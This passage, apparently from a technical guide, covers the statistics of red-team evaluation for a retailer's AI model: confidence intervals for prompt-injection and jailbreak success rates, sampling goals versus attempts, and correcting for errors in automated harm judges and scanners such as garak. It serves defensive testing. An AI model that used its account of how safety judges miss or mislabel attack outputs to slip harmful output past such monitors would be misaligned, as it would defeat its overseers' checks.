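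For the retailer, this gives an interval of roughly 5% to 20%. The interval is wide because the result depends heavily on a few goals. About 13% of the resampled sets contain neither of the two weakest goals, while others contain them four or five times. Resampling the 400 attempts individually would miss this variation and produce an interval close to the original 9.2% to 15.6%.

*Fig* uses the same approach, resampling whole scenarios within each behaviour together with all their models and repeats. Its average rate is 45.2% (interval 40.5% to 49.7%). It also reports that the rate could range from 40.6% to 53.8%, depending on whether the attempts that nobody could label had all gone one way or all the other. A nightly report can include the same range for attempts with missing labels.

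The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of goals, with some variation among them. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, warns that a single group, or several groups with identical results, will produce an interval of zero width, which doesn't show that the uncertainty is zero. Bowyer and colleagues found that in small samples, both bootstrap intervals and normal intervals with a standard correction for clustering were too narrow. Only a Bayesian beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. The comparison somewhat favoured that model, because the simulated data came from the same kind of model. When they changed the assumptions about the true rates, the Bayesian model still generally did no worse than the normal approximation.

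Opinions differ on how far to go with Bayesian methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses mostly conventional methods in its software, but acknowledges that one of the intervals it recommends supports the case for Bayesian methods. It considers reporting no uncertainty a far greater risk than choosing the less suitable method, which seems right for a team that currently reports a percentage with no interval.

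### These goals, or goals like these

All the wider intervals describe how the assistant would fare against other hidden-instruction goals of the same kind. Sometimes the team only wants to know about the 40 goals it has. Statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), to which CAISI belongs, makes this distinction (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*). It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy as performance on the wider population that the questions represent.

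The retailer's interval depends heavily on whether the result is meant to cover only the 40 goals tested or similar goals as well. If the 40 goals are fixed, the only uncertainty is what would happen on further attempts at them, and the interval is about 9.7% to 14.3%. For similar goals, it is 7.1% to 19.5%. The fixed-goal interval is even narrower than the Wilson interval for 400 independent attempts. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, likewise finds that the ordinary formula gives unnecessarily wide intervals for a fixed benchmark. Two models may differ significantly on the fixed goals but not in general.

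The narrower interval is enough for an engineer comparing builds on the same goals, but anyone claiming that the assistant resists hidden instructions needs the wider one. The interval for success within ten tries is simpler to calculate because each goal counts once. For 14 goals out of 40, the Wilson formula with n = 40 gives the 22% to 50% interval in the earlier template, which assumes the goals are independent.

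Kaur gives an example of what happens when a report mixes up the units. According to Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, the model gave a more harmful answer than a fixed refusal for 4 of 328 prompts. Testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. The counts support an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. We can't calculate the share of responses because nobody published how many of the 1,640 were harmful.

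### What zero successes can rule out

If a slice has no successes in n independent attempts, the highest rate still compatible with the result is the p for which a clean run would happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If none of 60 attempts succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate, p, is 4.9%. The rule of three approximates this limit by dividing 3 by the number of attempts, which gives 5%. A slice with 0 successes in 60 attempts may therefore still have a true rate near 5%, or one in 20. The two-sided 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 6.0%. Its upper limit is higher because it allows 2.5% error at that end instead of 5%.

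Clustering weakens the result further. If the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six goals, and the correlation between tries at the same goal (ρ) is 0.3, a beta-binomial model puts the upper bound at about 11%. If all tries at a goal always had the same outcome, the slice would effectively contain only six tests, and the bound would be 39%. A slice with no successes has no variation from which to estimate ρ, so the estimate must come from other slices.

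The same equation gives the number of attempts needed to rule out a rate. Kaur calculates that it takes 299 clean, independent attempts to rule out a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. If the true rate were 0.1%, a set of 520 prompts would produce no harmful answers 59% of the time. A clean run can still be strong evidence where failures would be common. Kaur finds that, when comparing a 1% harm rate with a 0.5% rate, a clean run on 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. For rare and severe harms, a single harmful answer is the stronger evidence, and enlarging the test set soon becomes impractical.

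A bare "0%" doesn't allow any of these calculations, because it might mean 0 of 20 or, after rounding, 2 of 500. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) looked at zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found that the counts referred to different things. One counted repeated runs of a single task, another counted tasks with 30 tries at each, and a third allowed between 5 and 30 tries depending on difficulty. The audit took one early example per developer, so it does not show how common such reporting is. Kaur's preliminary review of nine developers' publications found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

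### Slices with no tests

A slice with no completed attempts has no attack success rate, because zero divided by zero is undefined. *Cortex* reports both the rate and the interval for such a slice as unavailable. Dashboards often show the missing rate as 0%, usually because a database query fills gaps with zeros, and this makes the least-tested part of the product look like the safest.

The report should start from the list of planned slices, so that one with no results still gets a row:

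| Slice | Goals | Completed attempts | Successes | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions, English | 40 | 400 | 48 | 12% | 7.1% to 19.5% |
| Direct requests, English | 160 | 1,600 | 32 | 2% | 1.0% to 3.8% |
| Hidden instructions, Spanish | 6 | 60 | 0 | 0% | up to 11% |
| Direct requests, Spanish | 20 | 0 of 200 | – | Untested | – |
| Direct requests, Polish | 0 | 0 | – | Untested | – |

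The fourth row had 20 goals, but every attempt timed out. A count of planned tests would still treat it as covered. Coverage should therefore be the share of planned slices that reached their minimum number of goals with completed attempts. If the minimum is 20 goals, two of the five slices here are covered, and the Spanish slice falls short with six goals. A team that wants to rule out rates above 5% after a run with no successful attacks should set the minimum at about 60 independent goals.

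Software that chooses its own tests can also create gaps. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes a method that repeatedly selects the prompts with the most uncertain estimates. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, it tried only 26% of the prompts with a budget equal to one response per prompt, and it needed four times that budget to try them all. The estimate for an untried prompt comes only from the starting assumption. The harness should try every goal at least once before such a method starts choosing the prompts.

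### More goals or more attempts

For a fixed number of attempts, the estimate of the average rate is most precise when the team tries as many goals as possible once each. The variance of the slice rate with G goals and m attempts at each is

p(1 − p) ÷ (G × m) × [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

The product G × m is the budget, so adding attempts per goal only makes the part in square brackets larger. With 400 attempts, a rate of 12% and a correlation of 0.3, the choices look like this:

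| Goals × attempts | Effective sample | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 400 × 1 | 400 | 9.2% to 15.6% |
| 80 × 5 | 182 | 8.0% to 17.5% |
| 40 × 10 | 108 | 7.1% to 19.5% |
| 20 × 20 | 60 | 6.0% to 22.6% |

Repeating the same 40 goals forever would raise the effective sample only to 40 ÷ 0.3, or 133.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule for a different measurement, assuming that new prompts are available and take no effort to write. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found a similar pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions within a category accounted for 72% of the variance, and using the budget for more questions and differently worded prompts, with fewer repeats, roughly halved the error. Attack goals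 may vary more or less than exam questions, and they take a lot of work to write and check.

Besides a precise average, a red team wants to know which prompts can fail. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested 5,694 prompts on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, once with 5 responses per prompt and once with 150. The share of unsafe responses was almost the same, at 7.50% and 7.54%, but the number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed about half of the prompts that could fail.

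The extra attempts can be focused on the prompts most likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model on the short run to rank the prompts that had not yet failed, using their wording and meaning. The top 10% contained 25.4% of the failures found later, compared with 10% expected by chance. A much simpler ranking, by similarity to the prompts that had already failed, did nearly as well. On a second small model, the top 10% of the trained ranking contained 18.7% of later failures.

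*Position* (2025), a paper on grounding AI evaluations in a theory of capability, proposes another two-step plan, called Neyman allocation. The team makes a few attempts at every question, estimates the standard deviation of each question's results, and divides the remaining budget in proportion to those estimates. A red team has to modify this plan because a goal with no successes in three attempts has an estimated standard deviation of zero and would never get another attempt, although its success rate may well be 10%. The team can fix this by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each goal's count before calculating the standard deviation. After an uneven allocation, the analyst must also average the goals' success rates, because pooling the attempts would give extra weight to the goals with the most attempts.

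For the nightly run, the retailer could try 200 goals twice each, since estimating ρ requires at least two attempts per goal. Before a release, it could make ten or more attempts at each goal that an attack has ever achieved, and at similar goals. It could report these results separately, because the team chose these goals where it expected the system to be weak.

### How large a slice has to be

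The required number of independent attempts for an interval of about ±w is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ w²

Estimating a success rate of around 12% to within ±3 percentage points would take 451 attempts if they were all independent. Attempts at the same goal are correlated, so the retailer would need 451 multiplied by the design effect. With ten attempts per goal, the design effect is 3.7, which means about 1,670 attempts across 167 goals. With two attempts per goal, the design effect is 1.3, and about 590 attempts across 293 goals would be enough.

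Detecting a change takes a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of noticing a change from p₁ to p₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, each run needs about

7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent attempts. For a fall from 12% to 6% this is 353, or about 1,300 with ten attempts at each of 131 goals. Smaller rates are far more demanding. Kaur puts the requirement for a fall from 1% to 0.5% at 4,670 prompts per run.

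Using the same goals in both runs helps a great deal because differences in difficulty cancel out. On the retailer's 40 goals, a fall from 12% to 6% would be about four times the standard error, so the team could be confident in it. The conclusion would hold only for those 40 goals, and a repair that merely blocks their wording would produce the same fall.

### False alarms across many slices

Suppose the report has 20 slices and marks any that differs from its usual rate at the 5% significance level. If nothing has changed and the slices are independent, the chance of at least one mark is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. On average, each report would mark one slice by chance. Running the report every night creates more chances for false marks, so it needs the methods in the section on judge changes.

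One remedy is to correct for the number of comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has really changed. Holm's method sorts the p-values and multiplies the smallest by the number of tests, the next by one fewer, and so on. Any adjusted value that falls below the one before it is raised to match. With 20 slices, a smallest p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.20 and no longer justifies an alarm. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, one version of a system failed a safety check 6 times in 72 and another failed once in 72. The p-value for this difference was 0.116 before correction and 0.579 after it. The paper treats the difference as a hypothesis for further testing.

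Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses some real changes. That may be too strict for a nightly run, where a false alarm only leads to a second look. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, misses fewer real changes. The simplest check is to rerun the flagged slice with new attempts and judge it on those alone. A chance result will usually disappear, and the rerun uses only one slice's worth of computing.

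### Partial pooling

Estimating each slice's attack success rate separately gives noisy results for small slices, while merging all the slices hides the differences between them. A hierarchical model estimates the slices together and pulls each estimate towards the average, more strongly for slices with less data. Statisticians call this partial pooling.

In its simplest form, the estimate for a slice with c successes in n independent attempts is

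(c + κ × μ) ÷ (n + κ)

Here μ is the average rate across slices and κ is the weight given to that average, measured in attempts. The model estimates κ from the results, and κ is large when the slices are alike and small when they differ widely. Suppose μ is 4% and κ is 50. A slice with 3 successes in 20 attempts has a raw rate of 15% and a pooled estimate of 5 ÷ 70, or 7.1%. A slice with 60 successes in 400 attempts has the same raw rate, but its estimate falls only to 13.8% because it has more data.

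The UK AI Security Institute developed software for models of this kind, described in *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes data in layers, with repeated attempts inside questions, questions inside subdomains and subdomains inside domains. Its models allow for variation at every layer and are meant to give stable estimates even with fewer than 20 results per evaluation. For a red team, the layers would be attempts, goals and slices. The institute's summary of *HiBayES* reports that a beta-binomial version fitted better than a plain binomial one on a set of agent tasks that models tended to solve either always or never. The retailer's goals show much the same all-or-nothing pattern.

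NIST's guidance recommends a related family, generalised linear mixed models, which NIST tested on results from 22 language models. In many cases they gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data. They also separate variation between questions from variation within a question. Models averaged about 83% on both a task about reading small tables and one about logical fallacies, but the table scores varied more between questions and less within each question. In red-teaming, a slice with a 12% attack success rate needs a few specific repairs if attacks on a few goals almost always succeed, whereas occasional success on every goal suggests a general weakness.

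Luettgau and colleagues say that a multilevel model needs no separate correction for multiple comparisons because it estimates everything at once. Pulling extreme estimates toward the average prevents many false alarms, but it doesn't guarantee any particular false-alarm rate, and it works well only if the slices are similar. The models also take more skill to run, because someone must choose the starting assumptions and check that the fitting procedure has worked.

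The main danger of pooling for a red team is that it can hide an exceptional slice, which is what the team is looking for. Suppose the retailer adds Polish documents, and its filters don't work in Polish. The true success rate is 30%, and attacks succeed on 6 of 20 goals tried once each. The pooled estimate is 8 ÷ 70, or 11.4%, which would not trigger an alarm set at 15%. Because no other slice has a similar rate, pooling lowers the estimate as if the high rate were mostly due to chance.

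Printing the raw count and its own interval next to the pooled estimate guards against this. For 6 of 20, the Wilson interval is 14.5% to 51.9%, and the pooled estimate lies below it. Because the two disagree, the team should run more Polish goals before trusting either. The team should also keep an alarm based on raw results for any slice where an attack could lose money or that covers a new language or tool, since the older slices may provide little information about it.

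## Measuring how often the judge disagrees with people

Every rate so far, including the 48 successes in 400 attempts, depends on the judge's labels being correct. Wan and colleagues found that judges gave different rates for the same outputs. The gaps were larger in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), which tested four automated judges on 596 model responses that human annotators had already labelled. The annotators considered about 45% of the responses harmful. Gao's results imply that a classifier trained for this task would have given a rate of 53%, while three small general-purpose models, prompted to act as judges, would have given 36%, 8% and 3%.

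A team can measure its judge's errors by having people label some of the same outputs. This works whether the judge is a model or a simple rule. Rules that check recorded actions go wrong in different ways, which a later section covers.

### Collecting human labels

The reviewers need a written rubric that turns the success rule into instructions with examples. *DoubtProbe* (2026), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, includes the manual for its three human labellers. They had to read the request and the response together, choose exactly one label, and give no credit for politeness or style. The retailer's rubric would also have to list the tool calls to check and include the team's decisions on rejected calls and requests for confirmation.

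The rubric is worth trying on a small batch first. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two annotators piloted the guide on 100 responses. They chose between refusal, harmful compliance, harmless compliance and incoherent text, rather than just success and failure. This let later comparisons with human labels show that the automated judge often mistook refusals for compliance but rarely made the opposite mistake. If two people disagree often in the pilot, the team should rewrite the rubric before anyone labels the real sample.

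Two people then label every output in the sample independently, without seeing the judge's label. A third person settles their disagreements, and the policy's owner decides any case that the rubric doesn't cover. The team should keep the original labels as well as the final ones, because the originals show how consistently people can apply the rule.

The sample should include randomly chosen outputs from every slice, both those the judge labelled successes and those it labelled failures. Reviewers who look only at the successes will find false alarms but no missed violations. Sampling without regard to the judge's labels is simpler, but 100 outputs from the retailer's slice would include only about 12 that the judge labelled successes.

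### The confusion matrix

Suppose the reviewers label all 48 of the judge's successes and a random 88 of its 352 failures. They confirm 30 of the 48 and find one violation among the 88. Each labelled failure represents four outputs, because 352 ÷ 88 is 4. Multiplying the counts for failures by four gives an estimate for the whole slice, in a table called a confusion matrix:

| | People: violation | People: no violation | Total |
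|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: success | 30 | 18 | 48 |
| Judge: failure | 4 | 348 | 352 |
| Total | 34 | 366 | 400 |

Three measures come from this table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of violations that the judge catches: 30 of 34, or 88%.
- Specificity is the share of non-violations that it labels correctly: 348 of 366, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of its successes that are violations: 30 of 48, or 62.5%.

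Without the multiplication, sensitivity would appear to be 30 out of 31, or 97%, and specificity 87 out of 105, or 83%. Both would be wrong because the reviewers looked at every success but only a quarter of the failures.

The table also gives a corrected attack success rate of 34 out of 400, or 8.5%, but the estimate of four missed violations comes from a single output in a sample of 88. The Wilson interval for 1 in 88 is 0.2% to 6.2%, so the judge may have missed between about 1 and 22 violations, and its sensitivity could be as low as 58%. The team needs to label more failures or combine samples from several nights. If the judge gives a numerical score, reviewers can sample more heavily just below the cut-off for success, as long as the analyst weights the outputs to correct for the uneven sampling.

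### Why raw agreement misleads

The judge and the reviewers agree on an estimated 378 of the 400 outputs, or 94.5%. A judge that labelled every attempt a failure would catch no violations, yet it would still agree with the reviewers on 366 outputs, or 91.5%.

Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for the agreement that would occur by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

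In the retailer's slice, the judge labels 12% of outputs as successes and people label 8.5% as successes. If their labels were independent, both would label 1.0% of outputs as successes and 80.5% as failures, so chance agreement is 81.5%. Kappa is the agreement above chance, 13 points, divided by the maximum possible, 18.5 points. This gives 0.70, compared with zero for the judge that always labels outputs as failures.

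*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) shows a similar problem with average error. A judge that rarely reports a success makes few errors when successes are rare. In one of the paper's tests, people judged 21% of the responses to be successful jailbreaks. A plain judge model had nearly the same average error as the paper's new method, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.07 to 0.58, compared with 0.61 to 0.69 for the new method.

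Kappa doesn't show whether the judge reports too many successes or too few, and it becomes uninformative when nearly every output has the same label. Gao's two annotators agreed on 75 of 80 outputs, but almost all the outputs were harmful, so Gao reported raw agreement instead of kappa. Kappa is most useful for checking that the two human labellers understand the rubric in the same way. For the judge, the team should report sensitivity and specificity, along with the counts used to calculate them.

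### Judges tested on attack outputs

Developers usually validate a judge on a fixed set of labelled responses, where it often agrees well with people. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a March 2026 preprint, tested whether such judges remain accurate on the outputs of attacks, which can be garbled or written in an unusual style. The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, using 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. A judge called StrongREJECT selected the outputs it classified as harmful, and people labelled 6,642 of these on a scale from 1 to 5. Outputs scoring 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, even if their instructions would not have worked.

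People rated 1,437 of these outputs harmful and 5,205 harmless, so almost four in five of the outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged were false alarms. The paper's text gives the percentages as 78% harmful and 22% harmless, but the counts show that these are reversed.

Four other judges then labelled a balanced subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average they did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on direct requests to a larger Gemma model. Changing the cut-off for success would not have helped much. The probability that one judge, JailJudge, gave a harmful output from Llama a higher score than a harmless one ranged from 48% to 64%, depending on the attack. Even when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge, average accuracy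 rose only to 70%.

These errors can change which attack looks best. The researchers multiplied each attack success rate by the judge's precision, which removes the expected false alarms. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This attack tries up to 10,000 altered versions of each request, so it has many chances to produce a harmless output that the judge mislabels as harmful.

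The same thing can happen with only ten tries. If the retailer's judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, it would mark 40% of goals as reached within ten tries (1 − 0.95^10) even if no attack ever worked. That is higher than the slice's reported rate of 35%. The goals with six or nine successes were probably reached, but all six goals with a single success could be false alarms, which would leave 8 goals out of 40, or 20%. A person should confirm at least one success for each goal before the team reports a rate within k tries.

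Adding more judges may not solve the problem, because agreement among judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did not reliably predict whether they were right. The paper measured agreement on a scale from 0, for an even split, to 1, for a unanimous verdict. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and still disagreed with people. Their mistakes also overlapped. Three of the judges were right 51% to 59% of the time overall, but only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that all the other judges had mislabelled.

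The near-chance accuracy applies to a difficult selection of outputs. People labelled only what StrongREJECT had flagged, so the test left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to recognise and make up much of an ordinary run. For the same reason, the test can't measure how many violations StrongREJECT missed. The judges are older open models, so the results are a poor guide to the accuracy of current ones. But they show that good agreement with people on a standard test set doesn't guarantee good agreement on attack outputs.

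### Detectors in a vulnerability scanner

Many teams begin with a ready-made scanner and accept its default judges. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) examined garak, an open-source tool that tests language models for weaknesses. Most of garak's judges, called detectors, are rules that search for particular words or patterns. The researchers ran 25 attack categories against three models and labelled each output twice, once with the default detectors and once with Grok 4.1 as a judge.

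The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of the 25 categories, and Erez and colleagues classed those 22 as unstable. In six categories, the labels differed on more than half of outputs. They differed on 97% of outputs for attacks that ask a model to support false claims, and on 1.3% for attacks that ask it to complete an offensive phrase.

Erez and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier to find out which labels were better. The default detectors agreed with it on 72% of outputs in the unstable categories, and Grok agreed on 89%. These figures, which the paper calls accuracy, measure agreement with a model. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses to check the verifier and agreed with it on 93% (κ = 0.85). That is encouraging, but one person's labels can't show how often people would disagree with each other. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also share some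 mistakes, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* did, which would make Grok look more accurate than it is.

The paper also reports that success rates can vary by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, a range the researchers calculated rather than observed. For each category, they took the success rate, then added and subtracted the share of outputs on which Grok and the verifier disagreed. The rate could move that far only if every disagreement went the same way.

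Agreement with the verifier peaked at 89.9%, when Grok replaced 17 of the 22 detectors. The default rules did better than Grok in four categories. A majority vote of three judge models scored 88.1%, slightly below Grok alone. Most of the improvement was cheap, because Grok cost $1.66 per scan to reach 88.6% agreement, compared with $5.25 to cover every category. A team can copy this approach by choosing a judge for each category and using human labels in place of the verifier.

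The scanner's own documentation, garak's *Detector Quality Metrics*, ranks detectors by F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It rates a detector as excellent if its F1 is above 0.8 and good if it is above 0.6. When at least 50 labelled outputs are available, it also calculates an interval by resampling. Some detectors have no score. The labels come partly from people and partly from language models, so a high F1 may again mean that the detector agrees with another model.

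F1 also depends on how common violations are in the test set. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an F1 of 0.90 if a third of the outputs are violations, and 0.73 if only 8% are. garak would rate the same judge as excellent in the first case and good in the second. A team can use F1 to choose between judges tested on the same outputs, but not to correct an attack success rate.

### Newer judges

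More recent judges agree with people much better in published checks, though most of these checks used ordinary conversations rather than attacks. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models apply cultural norms where they don't belong, compared GPT-5.5 with human labels on 200 responses. Kappa was 0.72, against 0.78 between the two human annotators. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable behaviour in conversation, six people labelled 30 responses each. They agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71) and with each other on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). Gemini 3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude.

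*The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) checked a much older judge, GPT-4, on attack prompts. Three experts labelled 100 responses to harmful requests, and GPT-4 agreed with their majority on 92%. It missed 13.2% of the violations and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the other responses. A keyword rule missed the same share of violations but wrongly flagged 53.2% of the other responses. The percentages imply only about 38 violations, so GPT-4's true miss rate could be anywhere from 6% to 27%.

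Judges this close to human agreement are good enough to be useful, as long as the team measures their errors on its own outputs and corrects for them. But these figures don't show that a frontier model has solved the problem, because *ScopeBench* and *EUDAIMONIA* contain no attacks and the GPT-4 check probably included many obvious refusals.

### Correcting the attack success rate

Medical researchers have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

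Let θ be the true success rate, Se the judge's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The judge reports a success when it catches a violation or wrongly flags a non-violation, so the expected reported rate is

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

The retailer's single night of labels contains too few violations for a dependable sensitivity. Suppose it also has several months of human labels for this slice, including early nights when attacks succeeded more often. Reviewers chose those outputs at random, without looking at the judge's labels. The team draws 100 violations and 200 non-violations from them and runs the current judge on all 300, which form its calibration set. The judge labels 90 of the violations and 190 of the non-violations correctly, so its sensitivity is 90% and its specificity 95%. The corrected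 rate is

(0.12 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 ÷ 0.85 = 8.2%

About 30 of the 48 reported successes would be real, 18 would be false alarms, and the judge would have missed three other violations.

When successes are rare, the result depends mostly on specificity, because nearly all the outputs are non-violations that the judge could wrongly flag. If sensitivity were 80% instead of 90%, the corrected rate would rise only from 8.2% to 9.3%. Small changes in specificity matter much more:

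| Specificity | Corrected rate, with 90% sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 97% | 10.3% |
| 95% | 8.2% |
| 91% | 3.7% |
| 88% | 0% |

At a specificity of 88%, false alarms alone would produce the observed 12%. If specificity is lower, the formula gives a negative rate, which analysts usually report as zero. A negative result may be due to chance, or the judge's error rates may differ between the calibration set and the nightly run.

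*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the reported rate by precision, which is simpler but doesn't account for missed violations. One of Gao's small judges had a precision of 89% but caught only 6% of the harmful responses. Its reported rate of 3% would stay near 3% after this correction, although people put the rate at 45%. Precision also changes with the share of violations. The retailer's judge has a precision of 90% on the calibration set but only about 62% on the nightly slice, where violations are rarer.

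### An interval for the corrected rate

The corrected rate is uncertain because the run has a limited number of goals and because sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. The approximate variance combines all of these:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-violations and violations in the calibration set. For n, the retailer should use its effective sample size of 108, which accounts for repeated attempts at the same goal. This gives a standard error of 4.0 percentage points and a normal-approximation interval of about 0.3% to 16.2%. Lee and colleagues recommend a version of the interval that adds a few imaginary observations to each count and works better in small samples. It gives the retailer a range of 1.0% to 17.5%.

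In their simulations, with a judge that had 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, the adjusted interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate where the judge's errors cancelled out. A larger run doesn't solve this, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong number.

About 83% of the variance in the retailer's estimate comes from the limited number of goals, 17% from the specificity estimate and less than 1% from the sensitivity estimate. More goals would therefore help more than more labels. Lee and colleagues also give a rule for dividing the labels:

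m₀ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − Sp)/(1 − Se)] × m₁

For the retailer, this means about five non-violations for every violation, or roughly 250 non-violations and 50 violations in a set of 300. The interval would hardly change, but the team would need to find only half as many violations, which are harder to collect. As with attempts, the interval should be wider if many of the labels come from the same few goals.

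### Prediction-powered estimation

Another method avoids sensitivity and specificity altogether. Prediction-powered inference measures how far the judge's rate differs from the human rate in a labelled sample, and subtracts that difference from the judge's rate for the full run:

corrected rate = judge's rate in the run − (judge's rate in the sample − human rate in the sample)

Suppose reviewers label 100 random outputs from the retailer's slice. The judge marks 13 of them as successes, and the reviewers mark 9. The corrected rate is 12% − (13% − 9%), or 8%.

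A refined version, PPI++, starts with the human rate in the sample and adds an adjustment based on the judge's labels:

corrected rate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the run − judge's rate in the sample)

The weight λ is 1 in the ordinary method, and at 0 the estimate ignores the judge. The analyst chooses the value that gives the smallest variance. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the ordinary method has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples.

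Their proof assumes that the labelled outputs are a random sample of the same population as the run. The retailer's calibration set is not, because a third of its outputs are violations. In that set, the judge reports 100 successes, 90 real and 10 false alarms, and people also count 100 violations. The two rates are equal, so prediction-powered inference would leave the result at 12%. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction is still valid here if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the calibration set and the run.

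The choice therefore depends on which labels the team has. Prediction-powered inference is better when the team has a fresh random sample from the run. The weighted confusion matrix also works well if reviewers sampled the attacks the judge marked as successes separately from those it marked as failures. Rogan–Gladen suits a calibration set that the team reuses from night to night, as long as they check that the judge hasn't changed.

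Using a judge sometimes adds little to the precision of human labels alone. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges gave a more precise corrected estimate than a random sample with the same number of human labels. GPT-4.1 mini did better than the random sample on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The gain also depends on the method. Suppose the retailer had human labels for a random sample of the run and an unlimited number of judged outputs. With its judge's error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would reduce the variance by only about 7% compared with the human labels alone, ordinary prediction-powered inference by about 30%, and PPI++ by about half. Rogan–Gladen's main advantage is that one set of labels can support many nightly runs.

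### When a borrowed correction fails

Using the same sensitivity and specificity for every slice and every version of the target saves labelling time, but it works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on all of them.

Suppose the retailer applies its English figures to Spanish outputs, where the judge's specificity is 90% rather than 95%. If the true success rate is 8% and sensitivity is unchanged, the measured rate will be 16.4%. Correcting it with the English figures gives 13.4%, which makes the target look much more vulnerable in Spanish than it is. Changing the target can also inflate the success rate. If the vendor's new model explains its refusals at greater length, the judge may misclassify more of them as compliance.

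Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that the size of this error depends on Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. Because the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by J, a given mismatch in error rates causes a larger error as J falls. The five-point difference in specificity adds 5.4 points to the Spanish result at the retailer's J of 0.85, but would add about 15 at a J of 0.3.

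Comparisons between two targets are especially prone to error. In Fiedler's simulations, when the judge had a J of 0.3 on one model's answers and 0.6 on the other's, correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates made the error in the comparison larger than it was without correction.

Fiedler found differences this large in practice, though with exam answers rather than attacks. When Mistral Large judged biology answers, J was 0.09 for one model and 0.38 for another, and a corrected comparison favoured the less accurate model with high confidence. On mathematics questions, the J values were closer, at 0.40 and 0.52, and the difference could have been due to chance.

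Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and checking whether the interval for the difference includes zero. If the interval excludes zero, the models need separate corrections. Even if it includes zero, sharing one correction may be unsafe, because a small sample can easily miss a real difference. A nightly programme can limit the work by labelling a new sample only when it adds a slice or the target changes substantially. Until those labels are ready, the report should show the uncorrected rate, with a note that no person has checked it, rather than apply a correction estimated from other data.

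## Detecting when the judge has changed

The corrections in the previous section work only while the judge's error rates stay close to the ones the team measured. Those rates can change because someone changed the judge, by switching to a new model version, rewording its prompt or moving the threshold at which a score counts as a success. They can also change when the judge stays the same but starts labelling different kinds of output, on which it agrees with people less often.

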